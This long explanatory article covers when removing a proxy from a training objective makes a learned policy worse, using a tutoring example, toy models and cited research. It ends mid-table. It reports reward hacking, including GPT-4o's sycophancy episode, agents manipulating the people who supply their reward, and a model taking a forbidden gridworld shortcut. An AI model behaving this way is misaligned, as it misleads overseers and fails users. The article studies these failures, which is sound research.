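# Removing a proxy from a training objective: when and why the learned policy gets worse

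## What it means to remove a proxy from a training objective

Many machine-learning systems, including tutoring programs, recommenders and chatbots, are trained by scoring each attempt and adjusting the system so that similar attempts score higher in future. Designers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they use a proxy, which is something measurable that tends to go along with it. Sometimes they later remove the proxy because the system exploits it or because they object to its use. The system trained without it may then do its job worse than the old one.

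Suppose a tutoring program teaches fractions to one pupil at a time. At each step it sets another problem, gives a hint or shows a worked solution. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose among these, usually a trained neural network. The *true goal* is what the designers want to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. In this case, they want pupils to understand fractions and still understand them months later. A computer can't measure that at the end of a lesson, so training pushes the policy to increase a different quantity, the *training objective*. Suppose this objective is the pupil's improvement between short tests before and after the lesson, plus some credit for every minute the pupil stays. The minutes are a *proxy*, a measurable variable that correlates with the true goal and stands in for it, wholly or partly, in the training objective. The test gain is also a proxy,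 though it is more closely related to the goal. *Cutting* a proxy means changing training so that the objective no longer depends on it, either at all or through a given route.

Lesson time is a reasonable proxy because classroom studies usually find that pupils who spend more time on a task achieve more, though the strength of the link varies a great deal. More time can also predict worse results. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a tutor for university students whose reward combines training time with learning gain, because earlier studies found that slow responders did worse in the final exam.

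The usefulness of such a correlation depends on the behaviour that produced it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under some *base policy*, roughly the ordinary behaviour the designers had in mind. In the paper's traffic simulator, where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, average speed is a proxy for total commuting time. While everyone drives in the usual way, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But the definition allows the proxy and the true reward to diverge by any amount in situations the base policy rarely reaches. Similarly, minutes may track learning among pupils of today's tutor but be a poor measure of it for pupils of a tutor trained over a million lessons to accumulate minutes.

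### Why designers take proxies out

The most common reason is *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its training reward in ways that do not serve the true goal, or that harm it. For example, our tutor can make a lesson longer with long-winded hints, or with problems the pupil mastered last week.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", but the law has exceptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between goal and measure takes extreme values. If extreme gaps are common enough, the very highest scores come mostly from those gaps, and pushing the measure further becomes useless or harmful. In the same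 formal setting, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case in which the measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. A common pattern in practice lies between these cases, with the true goal improving for a while as training pushes on the proxy and then declining. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the damage as the drop from the peak of that curve to its end. A designer who removes the proxy avoids that decline but also gives up the improvement before the peak.

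In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and the company believes that the update's new signals together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The episode illustrates why people distrust proxies, but it is poor evidence of what removing this one signal would have done, because OpenAI withdrew the whole update within days.

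A related worry is that a policy can earn more reward by manipulating the people who supply it. For example, a tutor whose pupils rate each lesson could learn to praise them for everything. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes this problem in systems that learn their reward from a human while they act. An agent that manipulates the human in such a system also manipulates its own learning process.

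Unfairness can be a reason to remove a proxy even when the proxy works well. Pupils with a quiet room and their own computer can stay longer, so a tutor trained to maximize minutes may come to serve them best. The designers may object to that and remove minutes from the objective, even if they know that minutes predict learning very well.

### Where the dependence can be cut

The simplest way to remove a proxy is to delete its term from the reward. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) gives an example from education, where the reward is the sum of five terms: a large bonus when the student completes the task, a small penalty for every time step, and three terms drawn from theories of learning. Deleting the time penalty would take one line of code, but it would also remove the pressure against needlessly long sessions, which is why the designers included it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward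 Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) also shows that leaving terms out of a reward usually does not make it unhackable.

Often there is no such line to delete, because the reward comes from a *reward model*, a network that developers train on human or automatic preferences until it can score outputs by itself. This model can contain a hidden proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that when training compresses many-sided preferences into one score, the score still reflects surface traits such as wordiness and deference, and the policy then exaggerates them because that is easier than giving better answers. Suppose teachers rate lesson transcripts, and a reward model learns from their ratings to score longer lessons higher. The designers can withhold the length from the model's inputs, but this may achieve less than they hope,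 because the model can still infer length from the number of problems and hints in the transcript.

Designers can also remove later outcomes from the training objective. A tutor rewarded at the end of a lesson has reason to steer every earlier step towards that reward, by whatever means work. Designers can instead train each step on *overseer approval*, a judge's estimate of how good the action is. Training then favours the action with the highest approval now, regardless of its later outcome. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) explains that the agent need not look ahead under this scheme because the judge's approval already takes the consequences into account. The training signal therefore omits any consequence that the judge fails to foresee.

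The most selective kind of removal takes out one causal route from action to reward and leaves the others. In the tutor example, even after the designers delete the credit for minutes, the tutor may go on stretching lessons, because longer lessons also raise the test gain, which is still in the objective. To remove that incentive too, the designers need a *path-specific objective*, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through a named variable. Roughly, it uses the test gain that would have resulted if the tutor had given the same hint but the lesson had lasted as long as it would have under some reference policy. A hint then earns credit for raising the test gain by explaining fractions well, but not for raising it by keeping the pupil at the screen longer. The calculation needs a causal model of pupils, and any error in that model carries over into the objective.

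These operations have no common name. "Proxy decoupling" is not an established term, and "decoupling" already has other meanings. *Proxy-RLHF* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses it for separating text generation from alignment with human values. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, it means that the agent can receive feedback on an action other than the one it takes. The evidence on how removing a proxy can make the policy worse is therefore scattered across several literatures: on *spurious features*, inputs that correlate with the right answer in the data without determining it; on biases of reward models; on *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning; and on the incentives an objective gives an agent.

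### Three meanings of "performance"

Whether the policy gets worse after the designers remove a proxy depends on whether one measures the old training reward, the *task score* (the number the designers use to report performance), or the true goal. The task score may itself depend on the proxy. The invented figures below compare the tutor before and after the designers remove the credit for minutes. The old reward is the test gain plus a tenth of a point per minute, and the task score is the number of exercises pupils complete per lesson.

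| Average per pupil | Trained with minutes | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the lesson | 40 | 25 |
| Test gain, in points | 4 | 5 |
| Old training reward | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Task score: exercises completed | 20 | 14 |
| True goal: skills kept after a month, out of 10 | 5 | 6 |

The old reward falls and the task score falls by almost a third, but the pupils know more. The first tutor had padded its lessons with easy exercises. The drop in the old reward is expected, because training selected the first policy for doing well on that quantity, and almost any other policy will do less well on it. The drop in exercises is less informative than it looks, because it follows largely from the shorter lessons.

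The last row could instead fall from 5 to 4, perhaps because the easy exercises were the repetition that made the skills stick. Every other number in the table could stay the same, including the better test gain. We therefore can't tell which of the two cases is true from a report that gives only the upper rows.

Even measurable goals can diverge in a real tutoring system. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects of some 43,000 hints and other forms of help on the practice site of CK-12, an American non-profit that offers free science courses. The help that most improved a pupil's second attempt at a question was not always the best for the questions that followed. They therefore let an algorithm choose the training objective separately for each question, and in a live trial of 166,000 practice sessions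 the resulting policy beat randomly chosen help. Language models are also trained on one measure and judged by another. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra point out that developers fit a reward model to human preferences, train the policy on the reward model's score, and judge the result by benchmarks such as school mathematics problems, assuming that these three steps fit together.

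Time spent in a product can be a misleading measure of success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, because less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI still tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which is also a proxy.

Researchers can measure the true goal directly if they build the environment themselves. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small grid environments, each with a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. In one of them, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile, and the agent is punished for stepping on it only if a supervisor is present. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in text versions of these environments.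 GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, and averaged 28.1 on the visible reward but 13.4 on the hidden one. The gap widened when they trained smaller open models directly on the visible reward. With a real tutor, nobody has the hidden measure, so claims about the true goal rest on delayed tests, surveys or judgement.

### The best possible policy and the policy that training finds

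If performance on the true goal drops after the proxy is removed, the *best possible policy* for the objective may have become worse, or the *learned policy* may fall further short of it. The best possible policy is the one that unlimited data and computing time would find. The learned policy is the one an actual training run produces, and it usually scores lower on that objective.

Removing a proxy worsens the best policy that training can reach when the remaining objective no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. If slow answers are the only sign in the reward that a student has not understood Bayes' theorem, and the designers remove response time from it, further training will not recover that information.

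Removing a proxy can also make the learned policy worse without changing which policy is optimal. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) describes a teacher program that is rewarded for bringing another learning program, its student, to a set level of performance as fast as possible. That reward gives the teacher little information about which steps helped. Adding a reward for each bit of progress provably does not change which teaching policy is optimal, yet in the experiments the teacher learned a more effective policy with it. Removing the progress reward because it doesn't affect the optimal policy would therefore produce a worse teacher.

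An older experiment, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010), shows how large the difference can be. A simulated bird moves through three short corridors and eats worms, which appear at the far ends. The designer wants worms eaten, and a reward of 1 per worm measures exactly that, so the task score and the true goal are the same. The bird cannot see a worm until it stands on it, and it does not remember where it has looked. Sorg, Singh and Lewis added a reward for taking actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same place. This is a proxy for finding food, and in the best mixture its weight was almost seven times that of the reward for eating.

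With the mixed reward, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, or about one every 13 steps. With the designer's own reward alone, it ate 0.0000086 per step, or less than one every 100,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random (0.0060). An agent that could remember where it had searched ate 0.1153 per step and did not need the extra reward. Removing the proxy therefore makes the forgetful bird lose nearly all its food. These figures somewhat overstate the proxy's benefit, since Sorg and colleagues tuned its weight by simulation in the same environment.

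In a companion experiment the bird could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped most at intermediate depths, where it sometimes improved results as much as planning two or more further steps. Once the bird could plan eight steps, enough to reach any worm, the extra reward brought no gain. Sorg and his co-authors conjecture that, in general, such rewards help less as agents become less limited. If they are right, the drop in performance when a weak system loses the proxy overstates the drop for a stronger one, at least where the proxy served only as a guide. A stronger optimiser does not make up for the removal of a proxy that carried information the rest of the objective lacks.

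## Two small models: a noisy measure dropped, an attribute left out

Two models small enough to work out by hand show how much removing a proxy can worsen results. In the first, the designers discard a noisy measurement and so choose less accurately. In the second, they leave something valuable out of the objective, and the optimiser uses it up. Both models are illustrations with invented numbers. They don't include learning, so later sections cover losses from too little training data or hard exploration.

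### Choosing among ten lesson plans

Suppose the tutor's designers have ten lesson plans and can use only one. Each plan's true value, V, is how much of the lesson pupils retain, and it is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The designers can't observe V, but they can measure the test gain A and the lesson time P, rescaled to the same units. Each measure equals V plus a random error of variance 1, and the errors are independent of V and of each other.

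The designers pick the plan that scores highest on some measure M. When V and M are jointly normal, a plan whose M lies z standard deviations above average has an expected V of ρz, where ρ is the correlation between V and M. The highest of ten independent normal draws lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. The chosen plan therefore has an expected value of

E[V] = ρ × 1.54.

If M equals V plus independent noise of variance s, their correlation is ρ = 1/√(1 + s). For A alone, s is 1, so the correlation is 0.71 and the expected value is 1.09. Averaging A and P partly cancels their errors, which reduces s to 1/2 and raises the correlation to 0.82 and the expected value to 1.26. Dropping P therefore lowers the expected value by 0.17, or 13%, even though P is no more accurate than A.

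The designers who dropped P still lose 13% if they search more widely. With a hundred plans, the factor rises from 1.54 to 2.51, but it multiplies both correlations.

### Adding a part that can be gamed

Now suppose some plans include long videos, which keep pupils at the screen without teaching them anything. P then equals V plus its error plus a gameable part, which has variance g and is independent of V. The noise variance in the equal average of A and P becomes (1 + 1 + g)/4, while the noise variance in A is still 1. The average is therefore worse than A alone once g exceeds 2. At g = 6, the average yields an expected value of 0.89, and the designers would gain 0.20 by removing P.

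They would gain slightly more by keeping P at a lower weight. The best weights are proportional to each measure's *precision*, which is one divided by its noise variance. At g = 6, A has a precision of 1 and P has 1/7, so their weights are 7/8 and 1/8. The noise variance of this mixture is 7/8, and the expected value is 1.12.

| Variance g of the gameable part | Equal average | A alone | Weighted by precision | Best weight on P |
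|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1/8 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1/22 |

The designers don't need to know g exactly, because any positive weight on P below twice the best one is better than removing P. If P has weight w and A has weight 1 − w, the noise is (1 − w)² + w²(1 + g). This is smallest at w = 1/(2 + g) and stays below the noise of A alone until w reaches 2/(2 + g). But the benefit shrinks quickly as g grows, to about 3% at g = 6 and 1% at g = 20, and designers might reasonably give that up for a simpler objective.

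The model leaves out two things that matter in training. First, the ten plans are fixed, and nobody writes new ones to score well on P. A policy in training produces its own candidates and can shift towards long videos, so g may rise and a weight that was safe at the start may become too high. Second, the gameable part is independent of V, so gaming leads to a poorer choice but doesn't make any plan worse. If plans with more padding also taught less, P would correlate less with V. The best weight on P would be zero if that correlation were zero and negative if it were negative, in which case the designers would do best to favour shorter lessons.

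### Leaving an attribute out

Gaming does harm the true goal in the other model. The tutor has 10 units of time to divide between new material, a, and revision of old material, b. The true value is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before, and the value falls without limit as either approaches zero. At the start, a and b are both 3, 4 units are idle, and the value is 2.20. The best division is 5 and 5, with a value of 3.22.

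Suppose that the training objective contains only ln a.

| Stage | a | b | Objective, ln a | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Idle units spent on new material | 7 | 3 | 1.95 | 3.04 |
| Revision cut to 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| Revision cut to 1 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Revision cut to 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

The true value rises while the optimiser still has idle units to use. After that, it can add new material only by taking units from revision, and by the time b falls to 1 the whole gain is lost. The objective rises at every stage, so the designers would see no sign of trouble in it. The early improvement also depends on the optimiser using the idle units first, which the objective does not particularly favour.

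Now add a crude measure of b, such as an alarm that triggers a heavy penalty when revision falls below 2 units. The alarm can't distinguish 2 units of revision from 5, so it doesn't help the tutor reach the best division, but it does stop the optimiser at a = 8 and b = 2, where the value is 2.77. If the designers remove the alarm because it measures revision so poorly, the value falls to −0.01 by the time b reaches 0.1 and keeps falling. Among the lesson plans, the harm from dropping P depended on how accurate P was, but here even a very inaccurate measure prevents an unlimited loss.

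### The general theorem and an objection to it

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its setting, L numerical attributes describe the state of the world, and each has a lower bound. A person's utility is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute. A cost function represents limited resources. It also strictly increases with every attribute, and it must not exceed zero. The agent's objective is continuous and strictly increasing, but it depends on fewer than L attributes. The agent keeps changing the world until this objective is as high as resources allow.

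If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. While an omitted attribute is above that bound, the agent can reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a *compactness* condition to show when omitting an attribute is disastrous. For any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. They prove that this condition holds if and only if every incomplete objective eventually lowers utility to any given level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

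The model of new material and revision fits the theorem exactly if the attributes are ln a and ln b. The budget keeps each below ln 10, so their sum cannot stay above a given level if either falls too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a larger example, a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers put in the objective.

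The theorem covers every incomplete objective. If the designers had already omitted one attribute, it implies an eventual disaster both before and after they remove another, so it does not show that removing a measure always makes things worse. This result does not apply to the alarm because the alarm in effect raises the lower bound on revision, and the theorem implies a disaster only when that bound is low.

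In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, partly for this reason. It is too weak, because it can hold when optimising the proxy does no harm. With a lower bound of 2 on revision, the condition holds, yet the tutor ends at 2.77, better off than at the start. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. Suppose we measure value by ab/(1 + ab), which ranks all the divisions in the same order as ln a + ln b but can't fall below zero. Compactness then fails, but the value still rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and then drops to 0.50 when b reaches 0.1.

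Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best feasible state at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. If so, fully optimising the proxy cannot reach the best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If so, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. With a lower bound of 2 on revision, the tutor example satisfies Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance. With a bound below 1, it satisfies both. Actual Balance is the more useful test for a designer who is thinking of removing a safeguard, because it depends on how bad the world would be with the unprotected attribute at its minimum. But it concerns only where optimisation ends, not how soon the damage begins.

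Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. If the agent can leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are, gains in a suitable objective are gains in utility. The tutor would then keep revision at 3 and reach 3.04. Alternatively, the designers can update the objective as the world changes, so that it always contains the attributes that matter most per unit of resources. Once a is 7 and b is 3, another unit of revision is worth more than twice as much as another unit of new material, so revision should be added to the objective. Neth objects that updating the objective this way requires the designers to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and they used a proxy because they could not do that. He suggests a less demanding rule: stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse. This would stop the tutor near 3.04, but only if somebody noticed that pupils were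 forgetting old material.

### Keeping the proxy but limiting how far it is pushed

Laidlaw and colleagues offer a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know what the proxy omits. It builds on their definition of a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy. They calculate this correlation using the base policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy meets each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. They standardise each reward by subtracting its average under the base policy and dividing by its standard deviation. If the average product of the two standardised rewards is r, and r is positive, the proxy is *r-correlated*. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

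By this definition, lesson time remains a proxy no matter how much of it the tutor can game. If the base policy picks a plan at random, the correlation between P and V is 1/√(2 + g), which is 0.71 without gaming and 0.35 at g = 6.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. For each thing the new policy does, we divide how often it does that by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of these ratios, weighted by how often the new policy does each thing, minus one. The result applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does.

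The largest gain the formula can guarantee for a given χ² grows with r, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². A weak correlation is therefore not an advantage, despite the factor 1/r.

The ten lesson plans show how cautious the guarantee is. Choosing the best of ten by A raises A by 1.54 standard deviations, and the χ² between the selected plans and randomly picked plans is 4.26. The formula then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.11, while the actual gain is 1.09. If the designers choose by the gameable P alone, with g = 6, the formula allows a loss of up to 1.11, but the actual result is a gain of 0.54. The formula is this cautious because it has to hold for every relation between proxy and true value that has the same correlation, including those in which the plans with the highest P are the worst.

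In practice, the method trains a policy on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in several simulators with known true rewards. In the traffic simulator, training on average speed without this penalty taught the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited. In a simulator of insulin dosing for patients with diabetes, the proxy was the cost of the insulin and the true reward was the patients' health.

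| True reward, in thousands | Traffic | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the χ² penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Designers who refused to train on average speed would be left with the base policy here, since no other reward would remain. The base policy is far better than the result of unrestricted training, but keeping it gives up most of the improvement that training on the true reward would bring. The more usual penalty, on differences in the policy's choice of action in each situation, did not help with insulin. Its best result was −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy, because small changes in each dose can add up to very different glucose levels.

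These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, and designers who can't see the true reward can't choose the strength this way. They also construct cases in which no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero, even though some policy is better than the base policy on both rewards. In these cases the penalty can still prevent a loss, if necessary by leaving the policy unchanged.

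Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the caution further. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. The least favourable true gain has an exact formula:

worst true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

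The expression under the last root is smaller than in the earlier bound because part of the change in behaviour is needed to raise the proxy. For the ten lesson plans, the guarantee for A is still about 0.11, while the possible loss from choosing by the gameable P falls from 1.11 to 0.74.

Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still entered situations that the base policy never encounters, where neither guarantee holds. They attribute this to too little training of the auxiliary network that estimates the divergence, and more training reduced the problem.

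In five test environments, their policies had better worst-case results than the earlier method's and remained competitive on the true reward. Part of the worst-case advantage comes from the evaluation, which used the same definition of the worst case and the same r as the training. Nobody knows r in a real application. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin.

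They also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features absent from training. An omitted attribute can therefore still cause problems for a designer who knows some of the relevant ones, as in the model of new material and revision.

### When a mistaken proxy still saves expert data

A proxy can also be useful when its answers are wrong. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) study a language model that learns from a small set of expert preferences and a large set from less reliable judges. Even unlimited data from the less reliable judges would, by itself, only teach the model to answer as they do. Zhu and colleagues ask when such data still reduce the number of expert examples the model needs.

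They illustrate their conditions with an experienced doctor and a student doctor. Two patients report headaches in the morning. The student blames stress, while the experienced doctor knows that a headache on waking can be a sign of a tumour and orders a test. The student's advice is wrong, but both doctors treat the two patients as the same kind of case and put a third patient, with fever and back pain, in a different group. Zhu and colleagues give four conditions that together are sufficient:

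- The expert gives two questions the same distribution of answers exactly when the proxy judge does.
- Every distribution of answers that the expert gives to some question is one that the proxy judge gives to some question, though perhaps the wrong one.
- A small number of dimensions, D, is enough to describe these distributions of answers.
- Where the proxy judge's answers to two questions are close, the expert's answers are not far apart. More exactly, the distance between the expert's answers is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the proxy judge's.

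The slides for Zhu and colleagues' conference presentation replace the first and last conditions with just the inequality from the last. This inequality already implies that the expert treats two questions alike whenever the proxy judge does.

Under these conditions, a model can learn in two stages. It first learns from the plentiful proxy data how to group questions and how to express answers. The developers then freeze those parts and use the expert data only to train a small adapter, which converts the proxy judge's answer for each group into the expert's. The sufficient number of expert examples grows exponentially with the dimension of what remains to be learned. Training on the proxy data first reduces that dimension to D, from the much larger dimension of a general-purpose representation of the questions.

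These conditions are quite different from a correlation. The student could be wrong about every patient and still satisfy them, if the mistakes are consistent enough for the adapter to correct. A reward based on the student's preferences might then fail Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy, and the developers would be right to remove it from the objective. But if they also deleted the student's data, the model would have to learn how to group patients from the expert's few examples.

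The conditions are demanding, and Zhu and colleagues don't expect them to hold for crowd workers without medical training. Their 2024 preprint contains no experiments, and its calculation assumes that the first stage recovers the shared parts perfectly. The calculation also compares two sample sizes that are each sufficient, which doesn't prove that a model without the proxy data needs the larger one.

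## Removing a correlated feature from a predictor

In both models in the previous section, the objective was given. Developers often learn it from data instead, and removing a feature then also changes how training uses the remaining data. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies this effect in predictors, which are programs that estimate a label, such as whether an online comment is toxic.

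A reward model is a predictor whose scores are used to train a policy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, in which developers train the reward model on pairs of answers so that σ(r(A) − r(B)) matches the probability that people prefer A to B. Here r is an answer's score, and σ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. If removing a feature makes the scores less accurate, the errors carry over to the policy.

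### Three causes of a loss

Khani and Liang call the features that determine the right answer *core features*. They distinguish three reasons why removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy.

The core features may be too noisy or incomplete to give the answer alone. In a blurred photograph, for example, the background helps to identify the object. The same problem made the lesson plans less valuable when the designers dropped lesson time. The remedy is to measure the core features better.

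The removal may also damage the core features. A Stanford AI Lab post on the paper gives the example of a program that recognises sports from photographs, where removing the athlete's gender can also remove the barbell. More precise removal would reduce this damage.

Khani and Liang found that removing a correlated feature can reduce accuracy even when the core features determine the answer exactly and are left intact. With too few training examples, many rules fit the data equally well, and removing a feature changes which of them training selects. More varied training data would reduce this loss.

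### One rated lesson

The paper's smallest example has two core features and one training example. For the tutor, suppose a reward model learns to predict teachers' ratings of lessons. The rating is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ is the amount of explanation in the lesson and z₂ the amount of practice. Lesson time is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is the time a unit of practice takes relative to a unit of explanation. Since z₁ and z₂ determine lesson time, it adds no further information about the rating. The only rated lesson has one unit of explanation and no practice, so z = (1, 0), s = 1 and y = 2.

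Khani and Liang assume that training finds the rule that fits the data perfectly with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does in simple linear models. Without lesson time, that rule is 2z₁, and practice gets a weight of 0 because the data never showed any. With lesson time, the model can fit the same lesson more cheaply by splitting the weight. The rule z₁ + s has a sum of squares of 2 instead of 4. Replacing s by z₁ + αz₂ turns it into

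z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

The model with lesson time therefore gives practice a weight of α, although no teacher has rated a lesson that contained any. The correct weight is 2. Removing lesson time changes the weight to 0 and its error from |α − 2| to 2. This makes predictions on lessons with practice worse if α is between 0 and 4, but better if α is 5, for example. Both weights are guesses, and the data support 0 no better than α.

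### The general condition

Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 covers any number of core features, d, and any smaller number of training examples. Let θ be the vector of true weights, so that y = θᵀz, and let β be the vector that produces the spurious feature, so that s = βᵀz. The matrix Π projects onto the directions in which the training examples lie, and I − Π onto the directions they never showed. Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the test data, and describes how much the core features vary there and together. Training gives s the weight

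w = βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ).

With or without s, the model predicts perfectly in the directions it has seen, so only the others matter. Writing U for (I − Π)Σ(I − Π), the difference in mean squared error is

error with s − error without s = w² βᵀUβ − 2w βᵀUθ.

Removing s therefore increases the error exactly when two conditions hold:

- βᵀΠθ and βᵀUθ have the same sign.
- |w| < 2 |βᵀUθ| / βᵀUβ.

The spurious feature must be related to the target in the same direction in the unseen part of the data as in the seen part, and its weight must be less than twice the best weight for the unseen part. The same factor of two limited the weight on lesson time for the ten lesson plans.

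Removal can help one group and hurt another. In a second example, θ is (2, 2, 2), β is (1, 2, −2) and the only training example is (1, 0, 0). With s, the model's effective weights are (2, 2, −2), which are correct for z₂ but off by 4 for z₃. Without s, they are (2, 0, 0), which are off by 2 for both. Removal therefore hurts groups in which mainly z₂ varies and helps those in which mainly z₃ varies. It reduces overall error if Σ₂₂ + 2Σ₂₃ < 3Σ₃₃. The prose of the paper and the Stanford AI Lab post swap the two groups, and the paper's inequality for this example is also wrong, but the results given here follow from the paper's proposition.

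Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature s can hurt the predictor even when s and the target y depend on different core features. With at least four core features, and unless β is a multiple of θ, one can construct a training set and two test sets such that removal hurts on one test set and helps on the other. Balancing the data so that s and y are statistically independent does not guarantee that removal is safe either. Removal is safe if s and y depend on different core features and the test data vary equally in every direction without correlations (Σ = I).

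### From prediction error to a worse policy

Removing the feature can make the policy worse even when it improves predictions. Suppose z₁ and z₂ now measure departures from the tutor's usual lesson, and the tutor may choose any departure with z₁² + z₂² ≤ 1. Training on a reward of 2z₁ + αz₂ moves the tutor in the direction (2, α), which gives a true value of (4 + 2α)/√(4 + α²). With lesson time removed from the predictor, the tutor changes only the explanation and reaches a true value of 2.

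| α | Error in the weight on practice | True value of the tutor's best lesson |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.60 |
| Lesson time removed | 2 | 2.00 |

At α = 5, removing lesson time makes the reward model more accurate but the tutor worse. With lesson time included, the reward model gives practice too much credit, which still moves the tutor in a useful direction. After the removal, practice gets no credit, so the tutor would cut it if adding it had any drawback, as the optimiser cut revision in the previous section. In this example, the removal makes the policy worse for every positive α. It improves the policy for negative α, because the reward model with lesson time would train the tutor to avoid practice.

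This problem is likely to arise in real reward models because preference data are limited. According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), such data cannot separate the true reward from wrong alternatives. More comparisons of the same kind may not help, since they can leave the same directions uncovered. The relevant Σ is that of the trained policy's outputs, which may vary mostly in those directions.

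### Digits, faces and comments

Khani and Liang tested whether the effect occurs outside linear regression with exact labels. They used three datasets and few labelled examples, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

In Double-MNIST, each input consists of two handwritten digits side by side, and the task is to name the left one. The spurious feature is the label of the right digit, which matches the left digit about 90% of the time. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to predict whether a person is wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature is a separate variable that records whether they are wearing earrings. For both tasks, Khani and Liang trained a small neural network on 1,000 labelled examples. Removing the feature did not change the images. The third dataset consists of Wikipedia comments. They trained a simpler classifier on 500 examples to detect toxicity, and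 replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a placeholder.

| Accuracy, % | Double-MNIST | CelebA | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 92.7 | 83.5 | 90.1 |
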